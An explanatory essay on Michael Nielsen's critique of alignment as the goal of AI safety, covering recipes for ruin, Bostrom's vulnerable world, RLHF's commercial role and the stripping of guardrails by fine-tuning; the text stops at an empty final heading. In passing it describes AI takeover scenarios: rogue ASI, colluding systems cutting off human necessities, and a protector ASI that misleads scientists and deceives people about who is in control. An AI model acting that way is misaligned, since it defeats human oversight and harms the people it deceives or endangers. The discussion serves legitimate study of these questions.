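# Michael Nielsen's case against making alignment the goal of AI safety

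## Who is Michael Nielsen, and what does he argue?

Michael Nielsen is a physicist and writer at the Astera Institute, a research organization. Since 2023 he has published essays about artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that could quickly learn to do nearly all human intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent person. Many researchers fear that such a system would escape human control, and they work on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want. Nielsen takes that fear seriously, but he argues that the main danger is the destructive power an ASI would give to anyone who used it, whether or not humans stayed in charge. He thinks most alignment work speeds up the arrival of that power and leaves the world undefended against it.

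### From quantum computing to AI risk

Nielsen became known for his work in quantum computing, the use of quantum-mechanical effects to calculate. He worked on it at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1997 and 1998, and in 2000 he and Isaac Chuang published *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, which became the standard textbook. He later campaigned for open science, the free sharing of data and results. In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, Nielsen (2023) wrote that the question of how to make science and technology advance faster lay behind nearly all this work. He added that he had begun to doubt whether speeding them up was a good idea at all.

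Nielsen spent much of his time from 2011 to 2015 on AI and wrote *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a free online book about the kind of program behind modern AI. By his count, it has had 7 million users. Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, credit the book with helping to bring them into the field. Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural networks and declined any further involvement. Fear of catastrophe was only one of his reasons, since he thought the danger was probably a long way off. In 2018, though, he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Alec Radford and John Schulman, and watched Radford invent GPT-2, an ancestor of the models in ChatGPT.

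Nielsen's doubts grew into what he calls a personal crisis (Nielsen 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his neural-network book offline, but decided that he would be acting on reflex, without having really investigated the question. The essays are his attempt to investigate it. Nielsen likes technology, knows many of the people building AI and gave up an early place among them. He has doubts about staying out of that work, and wonders whether working toward ASI is the only way to help create a good future.

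### The terms of the debate

Nielsen's definition of ASI covers only tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and humans are not already near the limit. The first condition leaves poetry in a grey zone, and the second rules out noughts and crosses. He also assumes that the system has considerable ability to act in the physical world. In 2024 he guessed, without much confidence, that ASI was one to three decades away. The timing matters little to his argument, which concerns what follows once ASI exists, so doubts about whether language models can become ASI do not affect it.

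In the strict sense, an existential risk threatens to end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Nielsen uses the term more loosely, to also cover catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Showing that a particular weapon could not kill everyone therefore does not by itself answer his argument.

Technical alignment is work on an AI system itself to make it do what its user intends and stay within limits that society accepts. Nielsen compares this to designing a car that steers properly and isn't too loud, dirty or fast. The two aims can conflict, because some users intend harm.

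The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, a separate scoring model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the original model more likely to give answers that score highly. Developers use the same kind of training to make a model refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a pathogen. They may also add filters that screen questions and answers. Refusal training and filters are called guardrails.

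How long guardrails last depends partly on who holds the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some companies keep these on their own servers. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download and modify its parameters, and can "fine-tune" it, or train it a little further on new examples, until it stops refusing.

Loss of control is the scenario in which an ASI pursues its own ends and humans cannot stop it. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote influential versions of it. The ASI need not be malicious, since humans have wiped out many species simply because it was convenient, and an ASI might treat humans the same way.

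### The essays, 2023 to 2026

Nielsen worked out his position in public. Nielsen, in *xrisk*, an index page on his website, lists ten pieces from August 2023 to February 2026, and seven of them carry the argument:

- September 2023: Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, coined the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap way to do catastrophic damage to humanity, and called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist".
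- November 2023: Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised d/acc, a programme by the co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network for speeding up defensive and decentralizing technologies, but objected that it had no answer to recipes for ruin.
- December 2023: Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, took up Bostrom's idea that technology may eventually make civilization's devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger, and recast alignment as a problem for a whole society.
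- January 2024: Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, examined the policy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and found that informed people often disagree about which are which.
- December 2024: in the "wise optimist" essay, Nielsen separated the safety that companies have a commercial reason to provide from the safety that they do not, and proposed "coceleration", the joint development of safety and capabilities.
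- April 2025: Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, put the criticism of alignment at the centre for the first time, and in June added a postscript answering objections (a note on the page misdates it to 2035).
- February 2026: in *Which Future?*, the text of a talk at Astera, Nielsen introduced "external alignment", his term for making the world outside the AI system safe.

Nielsen became more critical of alignment work between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 he described himself as "genuinely torn" and did not oppose it outright. He thought practical alignment work might be humanity's only chance of building safe systems, or might hasten a bad outcome in return for a tiny improvement in the odds. By his June 2025 postscript, he believed that many of the people doing this work at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He added that he had never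 hoped so desperately to be "totally wrong". Most of his reasons, including the claim that alignment had made ChatGPT a success, were already in the 2023 notes, so his view changed more because he weighed them differently than because he had new evidence.

### The argument, step by step

Nielsen's argument is spread over several essays. Put in order, it has six steps.

1. Deep understanding of nature is dual use, meaning that it serves good and bad ends alike. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. The same holds on a smaller scale. A gene therapy may need a virus that evades the immune system, and whoever learns to control that property could use it in a pathogen. Nielsen does not claim that the harm must outweigh the good. In the 2026 talk Nielsen treats the balance as an empirical question about the universe, and says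 that progress so far has left good and bad uses thoroughly mixed.

2. ASI would speed up understanding. Anyone who can build one artificial mind more capable than Einstein's can also run a million copies of it, each a thousand times faster. Nielsen grants that the need for experiments would still slow some sciences, medicine among them, because nobody can deduce the workings of the human body from theory alone. He expects a great acceleration all the same.

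3. Some of what an ASI finds may be both cheap and ruinous. Nielsen thinks it likely that someone will one day discover recipes for ruin if science continues under its present institutions. He also concedes that nobody can prove this now.

4. Aligning one system does not stop other people from using such knowledge. In the January 2024 notes Nielsen calls this the stability problem. One company may build an ASI that refuses to help with weapons, but an army or a hostile state will set different limits on its own system. Keeping the weights secret buys only a little time in his view, because know-how spreads and costs fall. GPT-3 seemed huge and very expensive in 2020; four years later many open models were far better, and some of them cost relatively little to train.

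5. Alignment makes AI sell, and so brings the danger nearer. Customers, investors and governments all prefer systems that behave well, and their money and approval speed up the development of stronger ones.

6. Therefore people must build safety in the world outside the AI systems. In Nielsen's words, safety is "a property of a system in a particular environment". He likes to compare AI with fire. Societies did not deal with fire by inventing a safe match. They changed building materials, wrote fire codes and set up ways to detect fires and put them out.

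These steps support two charges against alignment. The milder one is that alignment is not enough, which follows if other people can build or modify their own systems. Few alignment researchers would object. Nielsen reports that they usually reply that governance and policy need work too, but he finds this answer too narrow because no government can change the structure of reality by passing laws. The harsher charge is that much alignment work does net harm. It depends on the claim about sales and speed, and on defenses growing more slowly than the dangers. A reader could accept everything up to step 4, reject step 5, and conclude that alignment researchers are doing useful work on one part of a larger problem.

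Step 3 matters for both charges. Nielsen says so in the November 2023 remarks, where he grants that people who believe nobody will ever discover such technologies may reasonably think existing systems of governance are sufficient.

### What Nielsen does not claim

In his April 2025 essay, Nielsen "emphatically" rejects the view that ASI will never go rogue, which some readers attribute to him. He also disputes several common reasons for dismissing the scenario. He answers the claim that nobody will build AI with interests of its own by arguing that personal assistants, military robots and trading systems all work "better" with more agency, so the market rewards it. He cites Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were dead, as a counterexample to the claim that humans would never hand real power to machines. To those who say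 people could simply switch off a rogue ASI, he asks whether anyone could switch off Facebook, now that society and powerful interests depend on it.

Nielsen denies that an ASI would be safe just because humans could control it. He gives perhaps his clearest reason in a footnote to the 2023 notes. If a malevolent ASI could use some capability to take over the world, he argues, then a human with an obedient ASI could probably do great damage with the same capability. On this view, loss of control is one case of the wider problem of too much destructive power being in too few hands or the wrong ones. He thinks attention to loss of control has had two bad effects. It has led people who find rogue machines far-fetched to dismiss existential risk altogether, and people who find them plausible to work on alignment as though control were enough. He also rejects "misuse" as a label for his own position.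 He sees no simple choice between misuse and rogue AI, because the way people deal with one strongly affects the other.

Some readers also misread Nielsen as wanting nobody to align AI. He thinks safe ASI requires aligned ASIs, and says so in a footnote to the postscript. After the April 2025 essay, some readers asked whether he wanted uncontrolled ASIs running around, and he answers in the postscript that they have confused solving the alignment problem with making ASI safe for humanity. His 2026 talk, in which he calls powerful and "stably aligned" AI an oxymoron, is consistent with this because his objection is to the word "stably". He thinks that developers may align a particular system for a time, but that nobody can rely on every later system being aligned as well.

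Nielsen illustrates this with an excellent swimmer who hopes to make the Olympic team. The swimmer notices that their arms are weak and decides to strengthen them. This helps at first, since stronger arms are probably necessary, but a swimmer who pursues arm strength for its own sake will eventually swim worse. Arm strength is a means to swimming fast, just as alignment is a means to making ASI safe. In a footnote, Nielsen imagines someone paying aspiring swimmers enormous sums to do bicep curls. The swimmers would end up with big biceps and swim badly. He thinks the pay and prestige of alignment jobs have a similar effect on AI safety.

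The analogy illustrates how work that is useful for a goal can end up harming it. It cannot show that alignment work has already done this, which depends on how much the work has sped up AI and how dangerous the resulting systems turn out to be. Nielsen's practical advice is narrower than the analogy may suggest, because it concerns where one more person should put their effort. He argues that companies will pay for alignment anyway, so that person can do more good by working on the kinds of safety that companies have no commercial reason to provide.

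## Could superintelligence uncover cheap ways to destroy civilization?

Nielsen's case depends on his belief that some technologies nobody has invented yet would let a few people do enormous damage for very little money. If no such technologies exist, or nobody ever finds them, an obedient ASI in the wrong hands is a much smaller worry.

### Recipes for ruin

In the December 2024 essay, Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a cheap way to destroy civilization that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. A recipe is dominant if it is extremely hard to defend against, whatever the surroundings and whatever other technology people have. Nielsen's example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He finds it implausible, but if it were possible, the only protection would probably be to suppress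 the branches of science that lead to it. He worries more about "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves without limit.

In the 2023 notes, Nielsen asks readers to set AI aside and imagine asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could, without arousing suspicion, build a device that would destroy the world. He uses the oracle to separate whether a recipe for such a device exists from whether an ASI could find it, two questions that people tend to conflate. Nielsen grants that an ASI would be far from omniscient, so it might greatly speed up science without finding the recipes. His intuition is that they exist and that an ASI could find them.

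### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a similar idea in 2019 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

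Bostrom illustrates the luck with an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also found that anyone could set one off with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and before long any inventive student could have worked it out. In Bostrom's optimistic version of what follows, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance, with harsh punishments for owning glass.

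The hypothesis itself is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- Weak preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
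- Weak global governance: the world has no dependable way to solve problems that need all states to cooperate, especially where national security is at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply doom, because a civilization could change the three conditions. Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently terrible technology appears, as one reader points out in the discussion of the online essay *Enlightenment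 values in a vulnerable world*, though some critics take him to be recommending it outright.

Nielsen's recipes for ruin are a more extreme version of Bostrom's black balls because they have to be cheap and easy. Black balls also include expensive technologies, such as a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first. In the June 2025 postscript, Nielsen admits that this requirement is a problem for his treatment of rogue ASI as a recipe for ruin, since the first ASI will probably be very expensive. He assumes that cheap ones will follow.

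In his December 2023 notes, Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. Nielsen believed this for most of his life, and he thinks many technologists still assume it without argument. He calls it only a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis. Both could be true of the same world, because a technology could kill a fifth of humanity without ending civilization. By 2026 Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. No state could have caused human extinction in 1900, but by 1960 the great powers plausibly could have, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering is now putting world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups.

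### How a danger can stay hidden

Nielsen begins his case for expecting such discoveries with the point that deep understanding is dual use. His main example is quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. Nobody could have kept the part that led to semiconductors and discarded the part that helped lead to nuclear weapons, because both relied on the same equations. He concedes in a footnote that nuclear weapons depend on a sudden transition to a runaway chain reaction, unlike his examples in biology, where people can often use the same control to heal or harm.

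Quantum mechanics did lead to a terrible weapon, but it requires material that is very hard to produce, and Bostrom counts only nine states that have the weapon. The example therefore shows that science can have destructive uses, but not that those uses are cheap, as Nielsen needs. To make that plausible, Nielsen relies on cases in which nature surprised the experts. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because an ingredient they had thought inert turned out to react.

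Nielsen's most extreme example is an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary flames, and whose sands are grains of magnesium. A thin coat of magnesium oxide, left over from a time when the air held a little oxygen, protects each grain. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. Then somebody learns to make some oxygen and an intense spark, and sets the sand alight. The magnesium burns so hot that it breaks up the surrounding carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen and keeps the fire going as it spreads across the planet. Any of the inhabitants could have started the fire once they understood the chemistry, though the idea would have seemed absurd to them before then.

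Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. Even if the chemistry is right, the story shows that a civilization could face such a danger without suspecting it, but not how often that happens.

Nielsen is only partly reassured when people answer such stories by saying that anything so easy would already have happened by chance. For example, they argue that if ice-nine, the invented form of water that freezes every ocean it touches in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, were possible, random jostling of molecules would have produced it long ago. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried almost none of them, whereas a person who understands water can search for the dangerous arrangements directly.

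### Environment, order and restraint

Nielsen at first thought that the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology determined whether recipes for ruin exist. He now thinks this was too simple. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. The order of inventions matters too. For example, long-range missiles held by many countries would be less dangerous if a working missile shield had come first. He also argues that there are so many possible technologies that people will never invent most of them, so it matters which ones a society chooses to pursue. His opponents can use this argument too, since recipes for ruin might be among the technologies nobody ever invents.

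The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a similar criticism of Bostrom in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He objects that the urn makes invention look like a lottery, in which people can only wait for a black ball and then try to police it. He would rather map the space of possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them where they are. He compares this to how a good car mechanic can tell which parts are likely to fail without knowing every part in detail. Ćirković admits that such a map would be very hard to draw, but thinks the burden of proof lies with those who call it impossible. Another difficulty is that a good map would also help anyone looking for a black ball.

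Scientists have already stopped pursuing one possible black ball, mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things generally use only one. Mirror bacteria would be artificial organisms built from the opposite forms. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them, and that they could spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. Until recently, researchers were working on some of the basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity. In December 2024, many of them joined other scientists in publishing a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, and publicly gave up the work.

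Curious people were approaching the danger of mirror bacteria without seeing it, much as Nielsen describes. Mirror bacteria are not a recipe for ruin in his sense, because nobody has made one and doing so would take great expertise. Researchers also held back before anyone had a product to sell. They would find it much harder to give up a field with large profits.

### Objections from experience

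Immense destruction can take little effort, though many people feel otherwise. Nielsen agrees that effects are roughly proportional to effort in many fields, but fire is a familiar exception. Energy is also less of an obstacle than one might expect. He calculates that if someone could turn electricity directly into a nuclear explosion, the power would cost about $50,000 per kiloton of yield. Nuclear weapons are expensive because the materials and the engineering are difficult, and a discovery could in principle make either easier.

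Nielsen offers Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in 1987, as a counterexample to the hope that hardly anyone wants to kill everyone. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Many were educated people in their twenties and thirties, and some had scientific training. The cult first predicted an apocalypse that would begin with a nuclear war between Japan and the United States. After it failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders set out to cause the apocalypse themselves. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. By Nielsen's account, their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands.

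Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people want to destroy civilization, and that this motive can survive in an organization with money and scientists. The cult still fell far short of its aims, which shows how hard mass killing was in the 1990s. Nielsen fears that ASI would give such groups the competence they have lacked. He adds that people who want power rather than an apocalypse may also build doomsday weapons, as the nuclear states did to deter one another. Ćirković thinks Bostrom pays too little attention to where the apocalyptic residual comes from. He suggests that totalitarian movements and regimes radicalize a large part of it. If so, opposing them would reduce the danger, and heavy surveillance might increase it.

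Nielsen admits that the long decline of violence is harder to answer. Over about four centuries, science and technology have given individuals far more power, yet people have become much safer from one another. He credits stronger norms, institutions and habits of cooperation, and he accepts that these may continue to outpace the dangers. But he thinks people would have to achieve this again under harder conditions. The trend is also weak evidence about recipes for ruin, because it mostly reflects ordinary violence, which can decline even as the worst harm one person could do increases.

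In the April 2025 essay, Nielsen considers the best sceptical reply to be that institutions have always adapted. Governments were slow to deal with asbestos and leaded petrol, but he accepts that for each such failure there are thousands of innovations whose early problems society largely overcame. Many of the disasters he feared as a boy, such as runaway population growth, never came. He expects the same approach to work well with AI in the short term. But institutions respond after a problem appears, and he doubts they would always have enough time. If ASI produced new dangers much faster, or if the first accident were large enough, there might be no chance to learn from it. He takes little comfort from the history of nuclear weapons, since on at least two occasions one man's decision prevented a full-scale exchange.

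### Does AI speed up discovery?

Experienced scientists often object that research depends on experiments, and that being cleverer does not make cells grow faster. Nielsen accepts this for medicine and similar sciences, where much depends on accidents of evolution that people have to observe. Thinking can discover much more where an accurate theory already exists. For example, mathematicians and computer scientists discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, without a laboratory.

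Recent evidence fits this division. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). A computer checked every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), who maintain the proof-checking language the proof is written in, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. With some human guidance, AI can therefore make discoveries that the best mathematicians had failed to make for more than a century, at least where the work is entirely reasoning. The evidence from biology is less clear. Nielsen reported in February 2026 that models which predict protein structure had become useful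 for designing new proteins, though with significant limits. The experts he had spoken to disagreed sharply about how soon AI could design more complex biological systems to order.

A recipe for ruin must also be easy to follow, so it matters how much AI helps people without training. Two controlled studies had different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices solving biology problems on a computer were about four times as accurate with language models as with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested laboratory work, randomly assigning 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the language-model group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, which is not a significant difference.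 The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, though the data were also compatible with no benefit.

Practical skill was evidently still a barrier in the summer of 2025, when the laboratory trial ran. The trial could easily have missed a modest effect because so few people in either group finished, and the models it used were more than a year behind those of late 2026. Neither study tested anything like the ASI Nielsen has in mind, which could itself act in the physical world.

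### Why neither side can prove its case

Nielsen thinks three "persuasion paradoxes" keep people from settling the argument. The most convincing case for existential risk would be a detailed, workable plan for causing a catastrophe, but publishing the plan would create the risk. A strong enough warning would lead people to avert the disaster, so the prediction would fail. And if a human can describe a route to ruin in detail, finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. He argues that these obstacles would exist whether the fears were sound or "total baloney", and that they hinder both sides.

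People fall back on intuition, which Nielsen thinks depends on their training. Physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, so they tend to find hidden dangers plausible. Economists have less sense of what matter can do. This may well explain the disagreement, but it doesn't show whose intuition is better. An economist could reply that physicists know little about how societies adapt.

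The paradoxes partly protect the claim from refutation. If a critic asks for details, Nielsen can answer that it would be irresponsible to provide them, and if no disaster comes, a believer can say that the warnings worked. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the Vulnerable World Hypothesis in the usual way. Discovering a real recipe for ruin would be strong evidence against a Friendly World, but no number of harmless inventions could rule out a ruinous one later. The paradoxes are good reasons not to expect proof, but they are not evidence that the danger is real, because a mistaken fear would look just as vague.

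They are also less absolute than they sound. The scientists who warned about mirror life made a persuasive public case before anyone had built the organism, and researchers changed what they did. In 1946 physicists examined the specific fear that a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Experts can examine other particular dangers this way, in private if necessary, and researchers can keep measuring how much AI speeds up discovery and helps novices. None of these methods can test the general claim that some undiscovered recipe exists.

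## Does alignment work add to the danger?

Nielsen makes two independent claims against technical alignment. He argues that it speeds up AI development, because well-behaved systems attract customers and money. He also argues that it is unstable, because other people can remove the limits one developer sets or build systems without them.

### How RLHF helped chatbots succeed

RLHF began as safety research. Paul Christiano first wrote about it in 2015 and pursued it at OpenAI from 2017. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he saw it as a first step toward more ambitious methods, in which AI systems would help people judge work they could not check alone. Those methods also depend on learning from human judgements, and most researchers he spoke to thought this would take too many judgements to be practical. The first experiment, in 2017, went surprisingly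 well. His colleague Geoffrey Irving then started a team that applied RLHF to language models, and by the time Christiano left at the start of 2021, some of his colleagues were building it into products.

Nielsen compares ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which quickly learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he argues, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions. In his view, the alignment technique RLHF helped ChatGPT succeed, and that success helped start a heavily funded race to ASI. He likens alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Without those controls, bombs would explode at random, so nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear threat. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat "safety" and "capabilities" as opposite kinds of research,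 since most practical alignment work also makes systems more capable.

The comparison shows that bad behaviour can make a chatbot fail, but not that RLHF was the only way to prevent it. ChatGPT came six years after Tay and ran on a far stronger model.

### How much faster did AI arrive?

Christiano thinks RLHF mattered much less commercially than Nielsen supposes. He says that training a model to imitate good answers written by people works nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. In a footnote added partly in response to Nielsen, he guesses that his work at OpenAI sped up AI by perhaps a few days, and made him one of the 100 people who had sped it up the most, though not one of the top 10.

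Christiano also argues that delay has drawbacks. If developers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated their models for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed what the models could do. He expects most useful safety research to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so he sees little value in a pause long before then. He compares avoiding RLHF to opposing a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn voters against new taxes.

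In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it much easier to use than earlier models, and that it revealed abilities the public had not noticed. He thought people would have noticed them anyway by the time OpenAI released GPT-4. The two disagreed less than it first seemed, because the commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

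The commenter later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, as a test of what happens without RLHF. Sydney behaved so badly that the commenter called it "economically unviable". This is some evidence for Nielsen, but it depends on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the system. Christiano compared two versions of GPT-3, one with RLHF and one without, and found a real but modest improvement, though other commenters noted that the versions might also have differed in their training data.

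Nielsen calls Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing", but he has not offered his own estimate in weeks or years. His main answer, in the June 2025 postscript, is that each stronger generation of AI will continue to need better alignment to remain acceptable, and each improvement will help to sell it. Christiano's estimate of a few days cannot refute this, because it covers one person's work over a few years and Nielsen's claim is about alignment work as a whole. The total effect is hard to estimate, though, because companies would have worked on their products' behaviour even if nobody had feared a catastrophe.

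### Why alignment might not last

Nielsen's second claim does not depend on any of these estimates. He cites a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues that people can cheaply remove the guardrails from an open-weight model. More elaborate safety schemes don't reassure him, and he compares them to a soup with 123 ingredients that is deadly if the cook gets the amount of any one of them wrong by more than 1 per cent. With many developers, humanity would depend on many such schemes.

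Some developers will also want systems that behave differently. Nielsen points out that his own idea of a safe system is unlikely to match Vladimir Putin's, and as know-how spreads and costs fall, more developers will be able to build systems that fit their own ideas.

Nielsen adds that understanding reality is a clearer target for developers than aligning a system. Reality stays the same whatever people think of it, but people disagree about which limits a system should have, and they change their minds. He concludes that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones.

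This argument works better for guardrails than for control. An army that wants help with weapons will reject a system that refuses to help, but it still needs one that follows orders, so it has its own reasons to solve the obedience part of alignment. The likely result is many obedient systems with few limits, which is the outcome Nielsen fears most.

In April 2025, Nielsen cited models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an early example because they appeared to have few or no guardrails against requests for help with biological weapons. His source was a social-media post about a video that is no longer public.

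If a model's guardrails are all that stops people from using a dangerous ability, the protection lasts only until another developer offers the same ability without guardrails. This supports Nielsen, with two reservations. First, developers of open-weight models might stop releasing them, or governments might make them stop, if the danger became obvious. Second, even a short delay could matter a great deal if AI began to improve very quickly, because the first company to build an ASI might use that time to prevent anyone else from building one.

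### How Nielsen's view hardened

In 2023 Nielsen described an "alignment dilemma", in which people who take AI risk seriously seem to do wrong whether they work on alignment or refuse to. He was torn partly because those who refuse may learn less. Researchers learn fastest from real systems, where they can test their ideas, and he thought much of the early writing on AI risk was too abstract. He also regretted that the dilemma divided people who ought to be natural allies.

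In January 2024 Nielsen still counted successful alignment as a protective technology. He wrote that a society that put such technologies first would have to prioritize alignment, and would slow or pause any advances that made it harder. But he was already suspicious of the companies' argument that they must build stronger systems to learn how to align them. He granted that they might be right, but thought this approach would still lead to much more capable systems that nobody had aligned.

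By June 2025 Nielsen thought it "almost never makes sense" for one more person to work on the kinds of safety that the market already supplies, which in his view include most alignment. In 2026 he went further and called powerful, stably aligned AI an oxymoron. He also described a feedback loop in which companies train alignment researchers, their work helps AI spread, and that spread creates jobs for more researchers.

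Nielsen's 2024 and 2025 positions are compatible, because a technology can be protective if it succeeds, even if one more person working on it would add little. His 2026 claim is harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. If no powerful system can stay aligned, the success he had in mind in 2024 could only be temporary.

### Could an aligned ASI protect everyone?

Several critics reply that Nielsen underestimates what an aligned ASI could do. On LessWrong, a forum read by many people who work on AI safety, one commenter on Nielsen's April 2025 essay suggested aligning ASI to a principle such as never developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. An ASI should be at least as good as people at foreseeing the dangers of such technologies, and people have often foreseen them early. Physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction before they discovered fission, and biologists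 have warned about mirror life, which no one has made yet.

Such an ASI would remove much of the danger from its own discoveries. Nielsen's essay already implies an answer, which is that somebody else will build an ASI without the principle. For the proposal to work, either every ASI must follow the principle, or one that does must be able to stop those that don't.

Another commenter argued that imperfect defenses only buy time, whereas an aligned ASI could provide a lasting solution by protecting people more reliably than any human institution. But it would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. Someone else replied that people could instead tell the ASI to preserve those institutions and intervene only against existential or near-existential risks.

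The May 2025 interfluidity blog post *Alignment is confinement* describes what life under such a protector might be like, comparing humans to its pets. Humans do not share one set of values, so the post imagines an ASI that tries to maximize some overall measure of human welfare. If a discovery could lead to mass death, that ASI might keep it secret and even mislead scientists who were close to finding it. People also value making their own choices. A crude ASI would ignore this and leave them safe but resentful, while a subtler one would let them believe they were in charge.

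The post expresses the same doubts as Nielsen about alignment with "human values", but it also shows that alignment could in principle deal with recipes for ruin. Humans would have to give up governing themselves. Nielsen wants safety that preserves liberal values, so he would probably reject this solution, though someone who thought the only alternative was extinction might accept it.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, raised the case of a singleton, which is a single ASI, or a single group controlling an ASI, that dominates the world. Byrnes argued that if a singleton is coming, then alignment is the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a means to safety, and one that plenty of people were already working on. He believes alignment work so far has probably made a singleton less likely, but has also brought forward the date when one might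 arrive. He calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

Nielsen's reply defends his career advice better than his claim about instability. That claim depends on other developers with different values, and a singleton could prevent them from building anything. Nielsen makes an exception for an organization that rises to "totalitarian dominance". In that case, almost everything would depend on what the singleton wanted.

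Another objection on LessWrong was that a rogue AI could kill everyone without inventing anything. If people let AI systems run their robots and much of their infrastructure, the systems could one day collude to cut off what humans need to live. The commenter expected Nielsen to answer that AI would then itself be the ruinous technology, but thought this stretched the idea of a "recipe for ruin", which is supposed to need few resources. Nielsen's assumption that cheap ASIs will follow expensive ones only partly answers the objection, since the expensive ones might be enough to cause the catastrophe. Better defenses against new weapons would do little in this scenario, whereas alignment would address it directly.

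Another commenter accepted that whether people can control ASI doesn't determine whether it is dangerous, but thought it does determine what to do. If people can control it, companies and countries should coordinate its development, and if not, they need something else, such as a pause. Alignment research is one way to find out whether people can control ASI, a use that Nielsen leaves out of his argument about speed.

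### When would alignment do net harm?

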